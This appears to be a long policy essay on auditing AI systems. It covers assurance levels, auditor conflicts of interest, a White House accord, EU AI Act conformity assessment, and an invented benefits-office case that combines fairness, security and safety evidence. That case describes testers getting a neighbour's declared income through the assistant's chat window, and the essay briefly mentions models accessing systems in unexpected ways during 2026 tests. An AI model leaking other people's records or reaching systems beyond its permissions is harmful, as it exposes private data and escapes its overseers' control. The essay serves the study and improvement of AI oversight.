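| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include a model's internals, its training, how the company uses its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company might show some material only to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

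The most useful part of the proposal is probably that auditors would examine the whole company, not only its models. Such an auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, which no test of a model would have revealed. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, whereas New York accepts a bias audit for a year.

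The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Discrimination is not a separate category. An auditor could treat a biased recommendation as unintended behaviour, but would not necessarily calculate an impact ratio, even at the highest level.

The company being audited usually pays for the audit, which is a problem at every level. Suppose an auditor with nothing to lose passes every acceptable system and 20% of unacceptable ones. A reader who initially thinks a system is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable should, after seeing a pass, put the chance that it is unacceptable at about 17%. If the auditor is afraid of losing the client and passes 70% of unacceptable systems, that chance is about 41%. Readers rarely know which kind of auditor issued a pass,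 so they have to put less trust in passes from honest auditors too.

New York has none of the protections that Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose a new body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work.

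They would help, but an auditor would still depend on the client for next year's fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A shared fund could pay them and assign one to each company, although companies would probably object to having no say in who sees their secrets. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal. The payment rules therefore deserve close scrutiny, but this possible gain is hardly a reason to prefer that companies judge themselves.

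### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are due to hire outside auditors before the end of 2026, on much vaguer terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that they signed with President Trump in September. Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

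The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review its compliance.

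The White House has said little about what the auditors will do beyond the phrase "monitor model safety". The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. That would cover incidents like the ones in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. But none of the dated commitments specifies what the auditor may see, what standard to apply or whether anyone will publish the findings. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who sees only what the company offers, and that audit would be AAL-1 at best.

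The deadlines also create a risk that some auditors will help write the standards they later check, because the companies are to hire them a month before their internal standards are due. Sarbanes-Oxley tries to prevent a similar conflict in financial auditing.

### Government testers

A government institute doesn't rely on fees from the companies whose models it assesses, but it may still need their permission. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, leads the work. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part, Newsday (2026) reports.

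Officials can have conflicts of interest too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary whose memo supported the case against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with Anthropic and the other companies. A government that buys a company's models, or is fighting the company in court, may not be a neutral judge of how safe those models are.

Congress could make outside checks depend less on goodwill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. The same paper warns that laws don't always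 require auditors' reports to be public, which makes it harder for others to learn what a good audit looks like.

### The case for closed review

The best reason to keep some evidence secret is its danger. A complete record of a weapons test would contain the questions and the model's best answers, and a detailed description of a company's safeguards would help someone get around them. Publishing a test also lets developers train their models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders often need expert help to interpret technical details. They also note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and penetration testers under controlled terms.

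This justifies less secrecy than companies may want. A developer can usually publish how many experts it asked, how confident they were, who paid the reviewers and how often its tests detected a model known to be dangerous, without helping anyone make a weapon. METR's discovery that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" involved no hazardous information. The rules of a review are usually even safer to publish. In September 2026 a coalition asked Trump, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), to release the framework behind the June order, arguing that a federal process for reviewing frontier AI must be public.

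A small circle of approved experts can also become too friendly with the companies. Groves and colleagues warn that when auditors rely on good relations with a developer for access, the system may favour auditors who portray the developer positively. A company can cause this without bribing anyone, by inviting back the reviewers it found easiest to work with.

### The case for open challenge

People affected by a system can raise objections that specialists may not think to test. The benefit recipients and advocates on Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, asked why an algorithm should pick out suspects at all. Outsiders can also help with the search for evidence. The 32 companies in New York's review came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so both the city and the state relied on a search that neither had done.

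But most affected people can't see the evidence they would need. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and nobody can calculate a selection rate from one case. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees called the burden of proof on an injured jobseeker impossible. This is a good argument against relying on individual complaints, but a weak one against open challenge, because the city could give people more evidence. Groves and colleagues recommend that a regulator keep all the audits in one public place, where applicants could compare employers, and lawyers could look for patterns.

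For independent researchers, the problem is that their methods may be illegal. Collecting data from a website against its terms of use can expose them to claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided that it follows established good practice. This condition is sensible, but it gives whoever defines good practice some power over who may do this work.

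An open process doesn't guarantee that affected people will be heard. In January 2023, New York City received 46 submissions in the last round of public comment on its draft rules. Thirteen came from civil society organisations and 20 from audit firms, employment lawyers, developers and hiring platforms. Labour groups, including unions, were poorly represented. Vendors pushed for narrower definitions, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. The city kept the independent auditor, but also kept the wording that lets employers decide their tools are outside the law.

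Evidence about catastrophic risk is the hardest to open to public challenge. A catastrophe could affect everyone, but nobody can point to an injury before it happens, and most people can't rerun a virology test. They could still check whether a company followed its own rules if the company had published those rules before it saw the results. For a standard like "very low risk", the company would also have to say what evidence would count as more than very low.

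## Can the three kinds of evidence be combined?

A buyer has to act on all of its evidence at once, even though different people produced and judged each part. In this invented purchase, a city's benefits office wants an assistant that reads applications for emergency hardship payments and puts the most urgent ones in a fast queue. Applicants can also ask it questions in a chat window. The office receives three reports:

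- Fairness auditors ran 800 past applications through the assistant. Half came from people who speak the city's main language at home and half from people who speak another. The assistant put 100 of the first group and 84 of the second in the fast queue, so the impact ratio is 0.84.
- Security testers tried ten kinds of attack. Nine failed. In the tenth, they typed a neighbour's address into the chat window and got the neighbour's declared income, and this worked every time.
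- Safety evaluators sent the underlying model 520 requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and it helped with none of them.

### Why no single score follows

The office could score each result out of 100 and take the average. The fairness result looks like 84 and the safety result like 100. The security result could be 0, because the testers got someone's private data, or 90, because nine in ten attacks failed. The average would then be 61 or 91. A rival product with an impact ratio of 0.70, the same safety result and no known leak would average 90, so which product ranks higher depends on how the office scores one leak.

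Expected cost is a more principled unit. The office would multiply the probability of each harm by what it would cost and add the results. Suppose it expects leaked records to cost $30,000 a year and unfair delays $20,000. It might put the yearly chance that this purchase causes a $10 billion catastrophe anywhere between one in a billion and one in 100,000. That adds between $10 and $100,000, so the total could be anywhere from about $50,000 to $150,000, depending on the probability the office knows least about. Testing the model on the 520 requests barely narrows the range, because it shows how the model responds to such requests, not how many people would make them through a benefits website or what those people could do with the answers.

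The results are also uncertain in different ways. With 400 people in each group, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.65 to 1.08, so the true ratio could be well below the four-fifths threshold, or the groups could be doing equally well. The leak almost certainly exists, but the testers may have missed others. The safety test found no failures, but it can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, even for requests like the ones on the list. Auditing another 4,000 applications would narrow the interval for the impact ratio, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about missed leaks or the safety failure rate.

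A repair can improve one result and worsen another. Suppose the vendor stops the leak with a filter that holds back any message naming someone other than the applicant. Many applicants who speak another language at home get help from a relative, whose name is on the form, so the filter sends their applications to the slow queue. If the filter moves eight applicants from that group and two from the other, the impact ratio falls to 76/98, or 0.78, which is below the threshold. Yet the average score rises from 61 to 93 if the leak is counted as 0 before the repair and 100 after it.

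Other changes affect the three results just as unevenly:

| Change | Impact ratio | Leak | Clean safety result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor adds a filter for questions about weapons | Probably the same | The same | Still no failures in 520, so the test can't show whether the filter helps |
| The vendor switches to a new underlying model | Unknown until auditors rerun the applications | May well survive, because the assistant can still open the records | No longer applies |
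| The office opens the scheme to students | Unknown, because the applicants are different | The same | The same |

The office could still make a decision by setting a separate limit for each result. For instance, it could refuse any product with a reproducible leak of personal records and require an explanation for any ratio below 0.80. The leak would then rule out this version, however good the other results were. But the office would have to justify each limit separately, and the tests can't establish where the limits should be.

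### One format for three claims

Safety cases offer a way to write different kinds of evidence in the same form. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. They warn that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different to another team, so it helps to spell out the details:

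| | Fairness | Security | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Claim** | The lower group's fast-queue rate is at least four-fifths of the higher group's | An applicant can read a neighbour's declared income | The model helps with fewer than 0.6% of requests like those on the list |
| **System version** | Assistant 2.3 | Assistant 2.4 | The underlying model, without the assistant's instructions or filters |
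| **Conditions** | Last year's applications, compared by home language | An ordinary applicant's account, using only the chat window | Single requests in English, with no second attempts |
| **Evidence** | 84 of 400 people compared with 100 of 400 | Steps that anyone with an account can repeat | 520 requests and no failures |
| **What would refute it** | A larger sample with a ratio clearly below 0.80 | The same steps failing repeatedly on version 2.4 | Clearly more than six failures in 1,000 new requests of the same kind |
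| **Who checked** | Auditors hired by the office | Hired testers, then the office's own staff | The model developer's staff |

The system version row is probably the most useful, because it shows that the three teams tested three different things and that nobody has checked the impact ratio of version 2.4. Readers could easily have missed this in three separate reports. The row also needs constant attention, because a vendor may build its product on another company's model. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model can change outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume it tested the version now in use.

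The entries in the last row can also be compared. The office's staff have confirmed the leak themselves, while only people who work for the developer have checked the safety result. The row could also include an AI Assurance Level to show how much access an outside auditor had.

The table also shows that the security claim is that something is wrong, while the fairness and safety claims are that things are acceptable. Adding up the number of "claims confirmed" would therefore be meaningless, because the total would mix good news with bad.

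The format doesn't make the harms or the strength of the evidence comparable. The table can't be used to judge whether exposing a neighbour's income is worse than making a family wait longer for money. Although the refutation row has the same heading in every column, the work involved ranges from ten minutes at a keyboard for the leak to several thousand more applications for the ratio.

### Sharing problems instead of merging communities

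The benefits office had to discover the clash between the filter and the impact ratio itself because each team had done only its own job. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar habit among AI ethics and AI safety researchers, which they call "compartmentalized coexistence". The two groups attend the same conferences, but one works on fairness and the other on alignment, so problems that involve both get overlooked. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe two other responses, trying to discredit the other side and refusing to engage with it. They prefer a fourth, "critical bridging", in which researchers look for joint work and keep a clear record of the disagreements they can't resolve.

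They propose starting with problems that the ethics and safety communities share, rather than trying to join the communities or reconcile their values. To find these problems, they listed the risks and remedies in each field, 116 risks and 149 remedies in all. One of them labelled every paper in their collection by title and abstract, first using only the list for the paper's own field and then using both lists. They treated it as a sign of overlap when an ethics paper fitted an item on the safety list, or a safety paper fitted one on the ethics list.

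They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and malicious use. Another is data shift, which happens when a system meets cases unlike those in its training data. Safety researchers mostly ask how much worse the system performs, and ethics researchers often ask whether it is still fair. Amsterdam's welfare pilot illustrates why the two fields might work together. A single trial on live applications showed that the model was no better than caseworkers and that its bias had reversed.

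Two fields can study the same topic and still have different standards of evidence. Ethics and safety researchers both want models that can explain their outputs. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations partly so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to someone appealing against a refused benefit. The ethics papers also often use methods that involve the people affected, while the safety papers almost never do. Each field could therefore adopt the other's problem and still reject its results.

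Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study communities because that would take sociological research beyond the scope of their paper. They expect work on shared problems to bring the communities closer, but they haven't tested this. They found that the abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They suggest that AI writing tools, which make prose more similar, may explain some of the recent change.

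### A common code for safety research

Navaie proposes a code of common rules for evidence, but only for research on AI safety and alignment. Its eight principles cover disclosure, complete reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, red teaming, uncertainty, and relevance to decisions. The duties grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea has to do little more than label conjectures as such, while a claim used to justify deploying a system has to meet all eight principles.

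The clean result from 520 requests would be in that top tier if the developer used it to justify selling the model. The developer would have to:

- write down its analysis plan before the test
- report any other tests that the model failed
- have its main claim checked by outsiders, for instance through an attempt to break it
- state what the result does not imply.

It could keep the dangerous requests private and show them only to vetted outsiders. But it would have to log publicly that it was withholding them, give a date for reconsidering, and name the people who approved the restriction.

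This would change current practice a great deal. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their own limits substantively, but none cited an outside check. Navaie also had eight papers scored against the code, and the scorers agreed well (chance-corrected agreement was 0.79). That suggests people can apply the code consistently, but it doesn't show that research following the code is more likely to be right. Navaie presents the exercise only as a test of feasibility.

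The code would help the benefits office challenge the safety report but not compare it with the other two. It has no rule for choosing which groups to compare or which fairness measure to use. Navaie intends the code to provide "auditability", meaning that an outsider can reconstruct and contest a claim, rather than to certify systems as safe.

If only one laboratory adopted the code, it would also take on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and expects that journals, funders and laboratories would have to act together.

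### One conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act goes further than either proposal because it makes one company responsible for several kinds of evidence. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against legal requirements. Article 10 covers the quality of data, including the detection and correction of bias, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider puts the evidence into one set of technical documentation but must meet each requirement separately, so excellent bias results can't make up for a leak.

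If the invented benefits office were in the EU, its assistant would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III lists many uses in welfare, employment, credit and education. But the vendor might do the whole assessment itself. Napolitano (2026) notes in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that most systems in that annex need no external audit before use, and that providers can declare that a system is not high-risk.

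None of this applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The dates were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

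A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The only such standard so far, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers how a company organises and documents its work. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and bias are still drafts.

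The drafts keep each field's own way of producing evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the cybersecurity draft, starts with the system's assets, vulnerabilities and threats, then moves on to protective measures, tests and acceptance criteria. Like a threat model, it covers what testers should assume the attacker knows. Napolitano reports that under the bias draft, a provider identifies the groups at risk, chooses and justifies a fairness measure for each risk, and sets its tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile".

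Fixing the tolerances first improves on New York's audits, which have no pass mark. But the provider still chooses the tolerances, and only the authorities see the profile. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body, describes the draft's scope as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". A company could therefore also have less bias to look for if it wrote a narrow specification.

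The 2026 amendments make some of the testing easier. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, if no other data would work and the provider deletes the sensitive data afterwards. This could fill the gaps that made many of New York's audits unreliable. However, the provider must not let other parties access the data, which could make it hard for an outsider to recalculate the result. The amendments also let many products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the people assessing bias may never see the evidence that a product met them.

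The third report in the invented purchase has no obvious place in this assessment. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and as of October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Act refers developers to a code of practice, which doesn't provide the same presumption of compliance. A benefits assistant could therefore pass its conformity assessment without anyone testing what information about viruses its underlying model can provide.

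### Trading zones

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison described how groups can cooperate without agreeing on what their work means. He compared theorists, experimenters and instrument makers to peoples who trade with each other. Two peoples can agree on an exchange even if they value the same goods for unrelated reasons. They often develop a pidgin, a simplified language with just enough words for the trade. Galison called the setting for such exchanges a trading zone.

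One of his examples is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists and radio engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to express hard calculations about electromagnetic fields as equivalent circuits, which engineers already knew how to use. The engineers could then build on his results without becoming theorists.

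The idea is close to that of a boundary object, such as the museum form that trappers and scientists shared, but it concerns the exchange more than the object. One can therefore test an attempt to join the fields by asking whether one group hands over something that another group uses, described in terms both can understand.

The six-row table could work as a pidgin for the benefits office. Before the vendor adds its filter, the security testers would tell the auditors which version will contain it and which messages it will hold back. The auditors would then rerun their 800 applications. Both teams need to mean the same thing by "version 2.5", but they can still disagree about what counts as serious harm.

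Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map is more like a list of what the fields could exchange, and it doesn't show that they do. They warn that when the fields work separately, one may rediscover the other's ideas without citing or learning from them. Navaie's code includes one real exchange, in which developers give restricted material to outside testers, who then try to break the developers' claim. But this exchange is among people who study AI safety and doesn't include fairness auditors.

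The EU's conformity assessment collects the results in one file, which is a start. BSI, the British standards body, describes a project to explain how the separate standards relate, and the cybersecurity draft has a section linking decisions to accept security risks with the system's wider risk controls. But a compliance department could assemble that file from teams that never talk to each other. Once the rules apply, a provider rerunning its bias tests because of a security repair would be a good sign that its teams are sharing what they find.

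Galison's comparison also makes cooperation sound more equal than it often is. The vendor in the invented purchase controls the software, the data and the timing of each release. If it doesn't tell the auditors about the filter, they lack the information they need to cooperate.

### The case against a common standard

A common standard may push everyone towards measuring whatever is easiest to count. For example, Napolitano reports that the EU's draft standard on bias requires tests of a system's data and outputs but only recommends the harder and more expensive tests of how the system affects people in the real world.

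She describes a case that shows what this could miss. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed the preschool teacher advertisement to women 93% of the time and the mechanic advertisement to women 6% of the time. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that the algorithm looks for the people most interested in an advertisement. By that measure, the algorithm may have been working well. The French equalities regulator found it discriminatory after outsiders had measured who saw the advertisements.

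Separate methods also catch different failures. If three checks each miss a fault 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they share a method and a blind spot, all three could miss it 30% of the time. In the invented purchase, a table of selection rates would not have revealed the leak, and attacking the chat window would not have shown how the filter treated applicants who had help from relatives.

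A standard can also make early mistakes harder to correct. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that, to save time, some AI standards may skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The standards bodies would then address comments from that consultation in the next version. If they did this with the bias draft, someone who objected that it measures the wrong things could persuade them and still see the first version go into use unchanged. Outsiders also have trouble following the process, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

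These objections are strong against a common measure but much weaker against a common format. The six-row table only requires fairness auditors and security testers to write down which version they tested, under what conditions, and what would change their minds. Auditors don't have to run attacks, and testers don't have to calculate ratios. Navaie compares the modest aim of the proposed code to clinical research, where trials can't cover every kind of patient, but rules about evidence still make claims for a treatment more reliable and easier to contest.

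A developer could also game the format by writing that only "a confirmed catastrophe" would refute its claim, which fills in the row without risking anything. Navaie expects some people to treat any set of rules as a box-ticking exercise, and proposes spot checks, a public channel for corrections, and a lottery that selects some claims for independent verification. The lottery would be particularly useful here, because developers who don't know which claims outsiders will check have a reason to make all of them checkable.
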